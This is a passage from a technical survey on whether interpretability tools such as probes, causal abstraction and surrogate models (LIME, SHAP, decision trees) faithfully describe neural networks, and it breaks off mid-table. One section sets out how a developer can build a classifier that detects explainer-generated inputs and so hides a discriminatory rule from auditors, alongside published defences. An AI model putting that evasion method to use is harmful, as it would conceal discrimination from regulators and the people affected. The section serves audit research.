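An error in the concept map may not show up in any test on real images. Take a hidden layer with two neurons, h₁ and h₂, whose values lie between 0 and 1. The rest of the network, the head, answers "stop sign" when h₁ ≥ 0.5. Every image that anyone has collected gives activations near (0.8, 0.8) if it shows an octagon and near (0.2, 0.2) if it does not. Two engineers each train a probe:

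- Probe A reports an octagon when h₁ ≥ 0.6.
- Probe B reports an octagon when h₂ ≥ 0.6.

Both probes are correct on every image. Under A, "octagon implies stop sign" is true at every point of the square, because any h₁ of at least 0.6 is also at least 0.5. Under B, it is false on a fifth of the square. At (0, 0.8), for example, B reports an octagon, but h₁ is 0, so the head does not output "stop sign".

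The fact that A gives a proof is no reason to choose it over B. Suppose that every octagonal sign in the data is also red, and that the network records redness in h₁ and octagons in h₂. Then B is the correct map, and its counterexample is a real fault: an octagon that isn't red, which the network fails to recognise. A's proof is still valid, but it is about red things. If h₁ records octagons instead, A is correct and B's counterexample is a false alarm. Blue octagons and red circles would show which map is correct, but the data contain neither.

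### Does the network use what a probe finds?

A probe can also be accurate because it has done the work itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. They built a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which the word keeps in every sentence. The tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorising them word by word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task:

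| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe is slightly more accurate than the linear one, but it could have reached that accuracy by memorising. Considering selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than those on the second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4).

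Control tasks have drawn objections. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has only one tag in a control task, so the best strategy is pure memorisation and the task doesn't look much like natural language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works by prompting the model scored 74 percent on a control task. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite.

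A control probe has to be able to use the same shortcut that the real probe might use. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will work when transplanted. Earlier states work more often, so a probe could score well from a state's position alone. The control probes were therefore trained on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, on average by 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

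None of this helps choose between A and B, which are equally simple, or shows whether the network uses the information that a probe finds. Researchers test whether it does by changing the activations and watching the output. Raising h₁ from 0.2 to 0.8 changes the answer to "stop sign", while raising h₂ doesn't change it, so the network uses A's neuron but not B's.

One weakness of the test is that it produces activations, such as (0.8, 0.2), that no image in the data produces. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) lists a related assumption behind such tests, that changing the activations does not activate normally dormant parallel pathways.

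A more basic problem is that a concept map can be correct even if the network ignores the information the map reads. If h₂ does record octagons, B fails the intervention test because the network ignores them. Discarding B for this reason would hide the very fault that the rule should reveal. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give three conditions for saying that part of a system represents a property: the part carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the part can misrepresent the property. A rule about what an image shows needs only a map that reads the information correctly. Whether the network uses the information matters when the rule is about the network's reasons, such as a requirement that it brake because it has detected a pedestrian.

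### What is causal abstraction?

Causal abstraction extends the intervention test from one concept to a whole algorithm. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a step of the algorithm always has the same effect on the output as changing the matching activations in the network. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a puzzle that psychologists have given to infants and animals. It shows two pairs of objects, and the answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. A natural algorithm works out whether the left pair matches, does the same for the right pair, and compares the two results. To test whether a network works this way:

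1. Choose the activations that are supposed to hold the result for the left pair. In a small network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand, these are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁), which are equal only if x₁ and x₂ match.
2. Run the network on a base input in which both pairs match. It answers yes.
3. Run it on a source input in which the left pair differs, and copy the chosen activations from this run into the first one.
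4. Make the same change in the algorithm. With "the left pair differs" and "the right pair matches", it answers no, so the network should now answer no too.

The share of such swaps in which the two answers agree is the interchange intervention accuracy.

In trained networks, the steps of an algorithm rarely correspond to separate neurons. Researchers therefore apply an alignment map, a reversible function that describes the layer in new coordinates, and swap those coordinates instead. Geiger and others had earlier found the matching algorithm in a trained network this way, using only a rotation of the layer. The usual method, distributed alignment search, trains the map to make the swaps succeed.

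### Several interpretations can pass the same tests

XOR is a logical function that is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. A network could compute it as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a". In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests can distinguish such explanations. They used a network with two hidden layers of three neurons, small enough for an exhaustive search, and searched in two ways.

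In the first search, they tried every circuit, meaning every subset of neurons and connections with the rest removed. They kept the 85 that still computed XOR perfectly and found, on average, about 536 consistent ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates. In the second search, they started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that matched one algorithm's steps in every swap. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

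When the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median count rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. No network had exactly one reading in the first search, and fewer than 2 percent had exactly one perfect match in the second. Training a network on several logic gates at once lowered the counts but did not remove the problem. Exhaustive search is impossible in large networks, so nobody knows how far these results apply to them. In a bigger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few small layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

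Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation needs to be unique, since one that isn't may still be useful for predicting or controlling a network. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that interpretations cannot be unique, because each depends on a chosen level of detail. This justifies accepting both a coarse and a fine description of the same computation, but Méloux and colleagues were counting explanations that conflict at the same level. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a case in which adding interventions on single components made the explanation unique again. For verification, having several interpretations is harmless as long as the rule has the same truth value under all of them, but with probes A and B it is true under one and false under the other.

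The tests become uninformative if the alignment map can be any reversible function. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under some technical assumptions, such a map can make any algorithm for a task a perfect abstraction of any network that solves the task. The main assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations. The activations then identify the input, so a complex enough map can compute from them whatever the algorithm needs. It can also turn each swapped value back into activations that produce the required output.

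Their experiments suggest that this happens in practice, even in networks that cannot do the task. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm being tested has one intermediate step, which records the order of the names. A language model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task at around training step 3,000. But a complex map gave near-perfect interchange accuracy at every stage, including before training, when the weights were random.

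One reply is that a good interpretation should also work on new cases. Geiger and colleagues define "the network implements the algorithm" only relative to a class of permitted maps, and argue that which maps to permit is best explored in connection with generalisation and prediction. Sutter and colleagues' own results give this some support. The complex map did badly on test sentences with names that had not appeared in training. It did work on new sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary test set would not have revealed the problem. Linear maps followed the model's real ability more closely, though they sometimes scored higher than the model itself.

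Even linear maps can mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) begins with a thought experiment in which a language model correctly continues "the key" with "is" and "the keys" with "are". A neuron is added that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before. Swapping values between a sentence about a man and one about a woman, along a direction halfway between the new neuron and the direction that controls the verb, can change "is" to "are", as if the model chose the verb by gender. This happens because the new neuron's value differs between the two sentences, and swapping along the halfway direction also changes the activation along the direction that controls the verb.

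The paper reports the same effect in real models, without any added neuron and with a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. In Llama 3.1 8B, this map seemed to find the step in addition that carries the one. A successful swap changes the model's answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81. But removing the two directions involved lowered the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, so the model probably doesn't need them to add. (This is not conclusive, because models can compensate for a missing part.)

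Makelov and colleagues described a similar illusion in 2024. Wu and colleagues replied that an interpretation isn't wrong just because it involves directions with no effect on the output. The *Parasite Features* paper responds that the error is joining two directions that have no causal connection in the model.

A milder form of this occurs in the two-neuron example. Suppose probe C reports an octagon when h₁ + h₂ ≥ 1.2. To test it, we swap the sum and keep the difference h₁ − h₂ fixed. This changes an image's activations from (0.2, 0.2) to (0.8, 0.8) and the answer to "stop sign", so C passes the test even though the head uses only one of the two neurons that C reads.

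| Probe | Right on all data | Passes the swap test | "Octagon implies stop sign" over the whole square |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: h₁ ≥ 0.6 | Yes | Yes | True |
| B: h₂ ≥ 0.6 | Yes | No | False at (0, 0.8) |
| C: h₁ + h₂ ≥ 1.2 | Yes | Yes | False at (0.4, 0.9) |

### Axioms for a valid interpretation

Interchange accuracy compares only outputs. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, also compare what happens inside. They treat an interpretation as a readable program whose steps correspond to successive parts of the network. One function, α, translates activations into the program's symbols, as a probe does, and another, γ, translates symbols back into activations. The program has to satisfy four axioms:

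| | For all steps up to a given point | For each step on its own |
|---|---|---|
| The symbols read from the network match the program's | Axiom 1 | Axiom 2 |
| Replacing that part of the network with the program leaves the final output unchanged | Axiom 3 | Axiom 4 |

Each axiom allows a small error rate ε. Axiom 1, for example, requires that for every step i

Pr[ αᵢ(network's first i steps on x) = program's first i steps on α₀(x) ] ≥ 1 − ε,

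where x comes from a stated distribution of inputs. Axiom 1 is stricter than Axiom 2 because small errors in separate steps can add up. Anyone can estimate ε by running the network and the program on test inputs, which need no labels.

Palumbo and colleagues tried this on a small transformer that decides whether 2SAT puzzles have a solution. These are like the 3SAT puzzles described earlier, but with two terms per clause. According to their interpretation, the first part of the network splits the puzzle into clauses, and 34 neurons in the second part then test different assignments of true and false. They described these neurons in two ways, with decision trees and with simple lists of assignments that turn a neuron on:

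| Description of the neurons | Puzzles where it gets the neurons' states wrong | Puzzles where using it changes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | 18.2% | 1.3% |
| Simple lists | 30.9% | 0.3% |

The simple lists describe the neurons less accurately but preserve the answers better, so a test of outputs alone would favour the less accurate description. The percentages are upper limits at 95 percent confidence. The replacements also depended on exaggerated activations. Palumbo and colleagues counted a neuron as on if its activation was above 0.5, but gave it a value of 2 when translating back into activations. Without this exaggeration, as many as a quarter of the answers changed.

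The result also depends on which internal states count as the same. For a network that does modular addition, an earlier interpretation matched the network on every test input when states with the same later effects counted as equal. When the comparison rounded values to one decimal place instead, one step failed on every input.

Palumbo and colleagues regard the axioms as necessary but perhaps not sufficient, and the two-neuron example shows how they can be insufficient. Suppose the program is "if there is an octagon, answer stop sign", and γ translates "octagon" into (0.8, 0.8) and "no octagon" into (0.2, 0.2). Probes A, B and C then all satisfy the four axioms with zero error, because the axioms concern only inputs from the distribution, and none of those inputs produces (0, 0.8).

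### Activations that no data point reaches

Testing on new labelled images has the same limit. If a probe makes no mistakes on 1,000 randomly chosen images, we can be 95 percent confident that its error rate on images from the same source is below about 0.3 percent. This bound helps us judge how often the English version of a rule will mislead people in ordinary use, but it doesn't apply to the parts of a verifier's search region where the source produces no images.

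A stricter approach requires the rule to hold under every map that fits the data. In the example, we could require it to hold under A, B and every weighted average of h₁ and h₂ with the same threshold. An average can reach 0.6 only if h₁ or h₂ does, so we only need to check A and B. Over the whole square, the rule fails this requirement because it fails under B.

This requirement is unworkable with few examples. If a layer has at least as many neurons as there are examples, as with Kim and colleagues' smallest concept sets, then for almost any new image, two linear probes can fit all the examples and still disagree about that image. Almost every new image would therefore count as an octagon under at least one such probe, so the network would have to answer "stop sign" nearly every time to satisfy the rule under all of these probes.

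The requirement is easier to meet over a smaller region. Suppose that h₁ and h₂ never differ by more than 0.1 in the data, and that we verify only points where this is true, as Cheng and colleagues did with neighbouring neurons. If B reports an octagon, h₂ is at least 0.6, so h₁ is at least 0.5 and the head answers "stop sign". The rule also holds under A and C, so the result no longer depends on which of the three is right. As in their method, a monitor then has to detect new images that break the limit. Someone also has to justify the probe's threshold, because a probe that reports an octagon when h₂ ≥ 0.3 fits the data too, and under that probe the rule fails at (0.4, 0.4).

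If the verifier finds a violation, people can also look for an image that produces those activations. If an image that gives (0, 0.8) clearly shows an octagon, A is wrong and the network has a real fault. If it clearly shows something else, B is wrong. In both cases, the image becomes a new labelled example in a part of the square that had none. Failing to find an image is weaker evidence, since one may still exist. If the image looks like noise, there may be no fact about whether it shows an octagon, so the user has to exclude such images from the rule or decide what the network should do with them.

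## Why does a surrogate that agrees with the network not settle what the network does?

Using a surrogate model avoids having to interpret the network's hidden activations, but any conclusion drawn from the surrogate depends on how faithful it is to the network. People usually measure fidelity as an average over a finite set of inputs, whereas a stability proof covers every input in a region. A surrogate can therefore score very well on average and still be stable where the network is not.

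### How people build surrogates

A decision tree classifies an input by asking a series of questions about single features, such as "is the patient over 50?". Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, fit a tree to an existing model by collecting the model's answers:

1. Estimate how the inputs are distributed, by fitting a mixture of bell curves to the training data.
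2. Start with a tree that has a single leaf and gives every input the model's most common answer.
3. At a leaf, draw new inputs that satisfy all the conditions on the path to that leaf, and run the original model on them.
4. Find the feature and threshold that best separate the model's answers, and split the leaf there.
5. Repeat, always splitting the leaf that brings the largest improvement, until the tree reaches a chosen size.

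The new inputs matter because few training examples reach the deeper leaves. On five tasks with neural networks, these trees matched the network's predictions more closely than trees from CART, a standard algorithm that uses only the existing data. The F1 score between tree and network was 0.956 on breast cancer data, compared with 0.949 for CART, and 0.842 on prostate cancer data, compared with 0.820 for CART.

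Bastani and colleagues also prove that, with enough samples, the procedure converges to the tree it would build from unlimited data. But that tree has the same limited size, and the procedure chooses its splits one at a time. The theorem therefore does not limit how much the tree can differ from the network.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, explains one prediction at a time. For an image x, it divides the picture into patches, makes many copies with random patches greyed out, and runs the network on each copy. It then fits a linear model g, which gives each patch a weight, by minimising

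Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g), with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²).

Here z is an altered copy of the image, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros that records which patches are still visible. D(x, z) is the distance between the copy and the original, so π gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Ω(g) penalises complexity, in practice by limiting the number of patches in the explanation, for example to ten.

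A linear model adds up separate contributions, but the network's score does not always work that way. Suppose an image has two patches, and the network's score for "stop sign" is 0.9 if both are visible and 0 if either is grey. If all four combinations count equally, the best linear model gives each patch a weight of 0.45. It then scores the complete image at 0.675 instead of 0.9, and an image with one patch missing at 0.225 instead of 0. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is highly non-linear even near the input being explained. They suggest measuring the fit on the altered copies and showing it to the user.

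The third common surrogate is a single linear formula for the whole network. To fit it, one runs the network on many inputs and chooses the formula's weights to minimise the average squared difference between its outputs and the network's, without using the correct answers.

### Measuring fidelity

Four measures are common, where f is the network and s the surrogate:

- The agreement rate is the share of test inputs to which both models give the same class.
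- The mean error is the average of |f(x) − s(x)|, or of its square.
- R² is 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the network's outputs. It equals 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a surrogate that always gives the network's average output.
- The worst-case error is the largest value of |f(x) − s(x)| over all the inputs in a region.

The first three depend on how someone chose the test inputs. The worst-case error depends only on the region.

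### When does stability carry over?

A proof about the surrogate applies to the network if the worst-case error is small compared with the surrogate's margin. Suppose that, for every input x in a region and every class j,

|f_j(x) − s_j(x)| ≤ δ,

and that throughout the region the surrogate prefers class c by more than 2δ:

s_c(x) − s_j(x) > 2δ for every other class j.

The network's score for c is then at least s_c(x) − δ, and its score for any other class is at most s_j(x) + δ. Subtracting gives

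f_c(x) − f_j(x) ≥ s_c(x) − s_j(x) − 2δ > 0,

so the network also chooses c everywhere in the region.

The factor of 2 is needed because the two scores may be off in opposite directions. If the surrogate's scores are 3.0 and 2.5 and δ is 0.2, the network's first score is at least 2.8 and its second is at most 2.7, so the network chooses the same class. If δ is 0.3, the network's scores could be 2.7 and 2.8, and it might choose the other class. When the sign of a single score decides the class, only that score can be off, so s(x) > δ is enough.

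With this rule, a verifier could work only on the small surrogate, provided that δ is known. The largest difference in a sample of inputs is only a lower bound on δ, and proving an upper bound is itself a verification problem involving both models. Agreement on the class at every point of the region would also be enough, but that is also a claim about every point. The average difference cannot replace δ, because a small average still allows an error of any size on a small enough part of the region.

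### A fault that the averages barely register

Take a surrogate s(x) = x for inputs between −1 and 1, where a positive score means class A and a negative one class B. The network computes the same function except for a narrow spike at x = 0.5:

f(x) = x − 400·ReLU(x − 0.495) + 800·ReLU(x − 0.5) − 400·ReLU(x − 0.505).

The three ReLUs form a triangle 2 units high and 0.01 wide, which the network subtracts from x. (A fourth neuron can supply x, since ReLU(x + 1) − 1 = x in this range.) At x = 0.5 the surrogate gives 0.5 and the network gives −1.5.

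On the interval from 0.4 to 0.6, the surrogate is at least 0.4 everywhere, so it is stable. The network is not, because its class changes near 0.5. The transfer rule correctly refuses to carry the result over, since it would need δ to be below 0.4 and δ is 2. The other measures look excellent, and they improve further if the spike becomes ten times narrower:

| | Spike 0.01 wide | Spike 0.001 wide |
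|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the class | 99.6% | 99.96% |
| Mean error | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
| R² | 0.98 | 0.998 |
| Worst-case error | 2 | 2 |
| Chance that 1,000 random inputs show no disagreement | 2% | 69% |

With the wider spike, a test on 1,000 random inputs will probably show some disagreement between the surrogate and the network, but on only about four inputs, so a report of "99.6 percent fidelity" would be accurate. With the narrower spike, most such tests will show no disagreement.

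Explanations based on slopes differ even more. The surrogate's slope is 1 everywhere, whereas the network's is −399 on one side of the spike's centre and 401 on the other. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) notes that the gap between explanations of a surrogate and of the original model can be arbitrarily large, and in this example narrowing the spike widens the gap.

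The spike is artificial, but trained image classifiers have a similar fault, since a pixel change too small to notice can flip their answer. But a narrow spike needs large weights, and a proven limit on how steep the network is also limits how narrow a spike of a given height can be.

### Different outputs on other inputs

Low fidelity near the input that an explanation concerns can also disappear in the average. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, trained a small neural network to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points and picked 50 points close to its decision boundary. For each one, Burger fitted a local surrogate (a logistic model, which has a flat boundary) to 3,000 random points around it and tested the surrogate on 4,500 others:

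| Distance from the point explained | Share of test points | Mean squared difference in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.109 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.084 |
| Over 0.7 | 78.3% | 0.044 |
| All distances | 100% | 0.054 |

The error close to the point was about twice the average. The average was lower because most of the test points were far away, where the match was better. These surrogates were supposed to be local, so the average mainly described the inputs that mattered least. At the 50 points themselves, the two probabilities differed by 0.19 on average. However, those points all lay near the decision boundary, where a flat approximation to a curved boundary is least accurate, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere.

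The mismatch can also appear only on a new kind of input. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, studied this with transformers trained on strings of nested brackets. The strings used 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep, and the model had to predict the type of a closing bracket at least 10 positions after its opening bracket. The model was almost perfect on bracket structures it had not seen in training, and about 75 percent accurate when the nesting was deeper than in training.

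Friedman and colleagues then simplified the model's second attention layer. This layer compares a list of numbers for the current position with a list for each earlier position to pick out the earlier bracket that the prediction depends on. The simplified models kept only the few directions in which these lists varied most over 1,000 training strings, or replaced each list with the nearest of a small number of typical ones. People often simplify a model this way before plotting its activations and working out an algorithm from the plot.

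With only four directions, the simplified model made the same predictions as the original on nearly all strings with familiar structures, but its predictions differed considerably on unfamiliar ones. With eight directions, it failed at depths 11 and 12, where the original still succeeded. Someone who studied only the simplified model would underestimate how well the original generalises.

Another simplification led to the opposite error. The original layer spreads its attention over several positions, while the simplified one put all of it on the highest-scoring position. The simplified model matched the original on every test set except the one with deeper nesting, where it did slightly better. So a surrogate that matches the network on one new kind of input may not match it on another.

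The results for computer code were similar but weaker. Friedman and colleagues trained larger models on Java and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The simplified models matched the originals less often on the new languages, but just as well on Java with deeper nesting. The gap was largest when they simplified a part of the model that copies words from earlier in the program. Predictions of repeated words then matched the original's 75 percent of the time for Java and as little as 61 percent for the new languages.

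One explanation is that the method keeps the features that vary most in the training data and discards those that vary little, even though they may be essential for unusual inputs. In the bracket model, the simplified version seems to have kept whether the nesting depth was odd or even but lost finer detail. All the models in the study were small, and Friedman and colleagues simplified one component at a time. They expect that simplifying several at once could widen the gaps.

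*Debunking Grad-ECLIP* (Cui and Fan, 2026) criticises a method for showing which parts of an image CLIP relies on. The method merges the parallel "heads" of an attention layer into one before it computes the explanation. This simplification goes unmentioned, and the result is presented as an explanation of the unaltered model. Cui and Fan argue that it explains the altered copy instead.

### Classifiers built to mislead LIME and SHAP

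LIME's altered inputs are often unlike anything in real data, and a dishonest developer can exploit this. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) demonstrated the trick in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*. SHAP is a related method that replaces some of the input's features with typical values and uses weights from game theory. Suppose a lender or court wants to use a discriminatory rule, and a regulator will inspect it with LIME or SHAP. The developer combines three parts:

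1. the discriminatory rule;
2. a harmless rule, based on an irrelevant feature;
3. a detector that separates real inputs from altered ones.

The combined classifier applies the discriminatory rule to inputs that look real and the harmless rule to the rest. The explanation method fits its surrogate mainly to altered inputs, so the surrogate describes the harmless rule.

Slack and colleagues used one-line rules rather than neural networks, and their detector was a random forest, a collection of decision trees. In one experiment, on records of 6,172 defendants in Florida, the rule labelled defendants high-risk if and only if they were African American. Applied directly to this rule, LIME ranked race as the most important feature. After the attack, it ranked an irrelevant made-up feature first for every defendant in the test set. In one example, the weight of race went from −0.42 to 0, and the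 made-up feature received a weight of 0.42. The combined classifier still gave every defendant in the test set the same label as the discriminatory rule.

The attack on SHAP was less complete. It moved race out of first place for 84 percent of defendants, and the combined classifier agreed with the discriminatory rule on 91 percent. When the harmless rule used two made-up features instead of one, the success rate fell to 67 percent.

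Burger's measurements suggest why altered inputs can be easy to recognise. Adding random noise to five numerical columns of census data produced physically impossible records 73 percent of the time, mostly because capital gains or losses were negative. Keeping the correlations between columns didn't help. LIME's generator, tested on a different set of columns, produced impossible records only 0.2 percent of the time, but almost all of its records contained fractions where the real data had whole numbers.

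The survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) lists defences against this attack that modify LIME and SHAP to generate more realistic inputs, which are harder for a detector to recognise. Carmichael and Scheirer, in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2022), instead look for the switch between rules by comparing the classifier's output on each altered input with its outputs on the most similar real inputs. Frequent mismatches suggest an attack, and discarding the mismatched inputs before fitting the surrogate makes race reappear in the explanations.

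On the three datasets from the original study, this method could separate all the attacked classifiers from the honest ones. For SHAP, any suspicion-score threshold between 0 and 0.12 worked. For LIME, the threshold had to be between 0.11 and 0.12, a range so narrow that an auditor with a new dataset could easily miss it.

In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on defendants and got nearly identical results. They then multiplied each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score, because the two methods fail at different levels of detector accuracy. The combination was more robust than either method alone, but they tested it only against detectors designed for LIME or for SHAP. They acknowledge that a fair comparison needs a detector designed for the combination.

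These defences make deception harder, but they do not prove that a surrogate matches the classifier on real inputs. An auditor with real records can at least check this by comparing the two on those records.

### The same outputs by a different mechanism

A surrogate can match the network on every input without showing how the network reaches its answers. Bastani and colleagues write that a tree that approximates a model well "mirrors the computation performed by the blackbox model". That is right if "computation" means the mapping from inputs to outputs, but not if it means the steps in between.

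The small network from earlier, with h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and y = h₂ − h₁, shows the difference. Wherever x₁ + x₂ is positive, its output equals

min(2x₂, x₁ + x₂).

This formula is a surrogate with a worst-case error of zero in that region, so every stability result for the formula there also holds for the network. But nothing in the formula corresponds to h₁, so the formula does not show what switching that neuron off would do. For the same reason, we cannot use a surrogate to check the requirement that the braking score depend on the neurons that represent pedestrians.

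When the match is only approximate, surrogates that fit equally well may also disagree with each other. Burger explained 250 predictions of a random forest on census data with several linear surrogates, each fitted to inputs whose features had been shuffled in a different way or not at all. Their mean squared errors on real neighbouring records ranged only from 0.0064 to 0.0066, yet the most important feature in the shuffled surrogates differed from that in the unshuffled one in 16 to 20 percent of cases. Drawing a fresh sample without shuffling changed the most important feature in 8 percent of cases.

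The trees of Bastani and colleagues also vary. When they fitted ten trees to the same model, two trees had the same question in the same place at 52 percent of their nodes on average. With ten times as many samples, this rose to 67 percent. An older method reached only 25 percent, so these trees are comparatively stable, but a third of the questions still depended on the random sample. The top question in a single tree may therefore reflect that sample rather than the first step in the model's computation.

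### Fidelity is not accuracy

Fidelity compares the surrogate with the network, and neither has to be right about the world. Eshbaugh (2025) tests how far the two kinds of agreement can diverge in *Faithful to What?*, which compares a neural network, a linear surrogate fitted to the network's outputs, and a linear baseline fitted directly to the data. On a dataset of medical insurance costs, the surrogate's fidelity was high, with an R² of 0.92. The R² values against the actual costs were:

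| Model | R² against actual costs |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.87 |
| Linear baseline | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate of the network | 0.67 |

This result is partly due to how the models are fitted. The baseline is the best linear formula for the data it was fitted to, so a linear formula fitted to something else will normally do worse. The size of the gap is more informative. Even with an R² of 0.92, the surrogate typically differs from the network by about 28 percent (the square root of 0.08) of the standard deviation of the network's outputs. That difference is large enough that the surrogate can lose what made the network better than a linear formula.

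Linear surrogates can also fail to match the network at all. When Eshbaugh trained a network on the curve x·sin(x), the network had an R² of 0.98 against the data, but the linear surrogate's fidelity to the network was −0.01. In this case, at least, the failure is clear from the fidelity score.

In a later poster with the same title, Eshbaugh (2026) gives results for house prices in California. The network and the surrogate learned only from the middle 80 percent of the income range, and Eshbaugh then tested them on the rest as well:

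| Income group | Fidelity (R²) | Network's error on prices | Surrogate's error on prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% | 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.29 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest 10% | 0.68 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

Fidelity was almost the same in the middle and at the top, but the surrogate predicted prices much worse than the network in the middle and better at the top. So the fidelity score didn't show which model to trust.

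But these surrogates were only moderately faithful. If a surrogate typically differs from the network by much less than the network's own error, its accuracy must be close to the network's, because its error is at most the network's error plus that difference. Confusing fidelity with accuracy is most harmful at scores such as 0.65 or even 0.92, which people may read as "nearly the same model".

A surrogate can also be faithful to a bad model. The diabetes model that Bastani and colleagues imitated had an F1 score of only 0.24 on actual diagnoses, so a perfect copy would predict diabetes just as poorly.

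### What a surrogate can support

Average agreement between a surrogate and a network is the right measure when the claim is about averages. Suppose the two models disagree on a share ε of inputs. Then for any group of inputs and any class, the share of all inputs that are in the group and receive that class differs by at most ε between the models, because the count can differ only where they disagree. One measurement of ε therefore supports many statements, including ones nobody had thought of when measuring it, which is an advantage over testing the network separately for each question.

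The guarantee weakens for small groups. If ε is 2 percent and a group makes up 5 percent of inputs, all the disagreements could fall inside that group. The surrogate's estimate of how often the group's members receive a given class could then be off by 40 percentage points. In the spike example, the models disagree on less than 0.4 percent of inputs overall, but on almost 4 percent of those between 0.4 and 0.6.

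Estimating ε requires comparing the surrogate with the network on inputs that were not used to build the surrogate and that come from the same source as the inputs the claim is about. As with a probe's errors, if the two agree on 1,000 such inputs, ε is very probably below about 0.3 percent. The estimate no longer applies if the source changes, as with Friedman and colleagues' new programming languages, or if an attacker chooses the inputs.

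Surrogates are also useful for finding things to check in the original model. The diabetes tree had an odd rule that classified patients over 50 with high cholesterol as low risk if they had certain unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. A physician suggested that these patients had recently seen a doctor, who may have advised them on how to avoid diabetes. Bastani and colleagues then confirmed that the pattern appeared in both the original model and the data. Anyone who used the model to decide who needs preventive care would therefore pass over patients who may be at low risk only because they already receive it.

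Ribeiro and colleagues made a similar discovery with LIME. A classifier separated messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94 percent accuracy, but LIME's explanation of one prediction highlighted words such as "Posting" and "Host". In the training data, "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the messages, and 99 percent of those were about atheism. These counts would be just as convincing even if the surrogate that prompted them had been a poor one.

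Low fidelity in some regions can also be a reason to use a second model, because the places where it disagrees with the network can be informative. In *Evaluation of Embedded AI Through Model Difference Analysis*, Deé-Lukács, Földvári and Pataricza trained a neural network to predict faults in the air supply of a metro train, and a set of readable rules to catch as many faults as possible. They then used a decision tree to describe when the two disagreed. They consider the most dangerous cases to be those that the rules got right and the network got wrong, and recommend that engineers examine those first.

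If a verifier finds an input where the surrogate breaks a rule, running the original network once on that input shows whether the network breaks it too. But if the verifier proves that the surrogate never breaks the rule, no single run can confirm that the network never does. In the spike example, searching the surrogate for counterexamples between 0.4 and 0.6 would find none and give no reason to run the network at 0.5.

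## Can a surrogate's fidelity be proved?

Fidelity can be proved, and a surrogate can even match a ReLU network exactly. But a surrogate that agrees with the network throughout a region has to reproduce everything the network does there, including narrow spikes, so it may be no easier to read than the network. Proving the agreement can also take as much computation as verifying the network directly. Researchers have tried several ways around these problems, some of which provide a weaker guarantee than agreement.

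### Converting a network into a tree

A ReLU network is linear once we fix which neurons are active, so we can rewrite it as a decision tree that checks one neuron at a time and has a linear formula at the end of each path. Schlüter (2025), in *Towards Formal Explainability*, builds such trees with symbolic execution, a program-analysis technique that runs a program on variables instead of numbers and follows both branches at every "if".

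Take the small network from earlier, with h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and y = h₂ − h₁. The first question is whether x₁ − x₂ is positive, which decides whether h₁ is on. The second is whether x₁ + x₂ is positive, which decides the same for h₂. Substituting the answers into the formula for y gives four cases:

| Is x₁ − x₂ > 0? | Is x₁ + x₂ > 0? | Output y |
|---|---|---|
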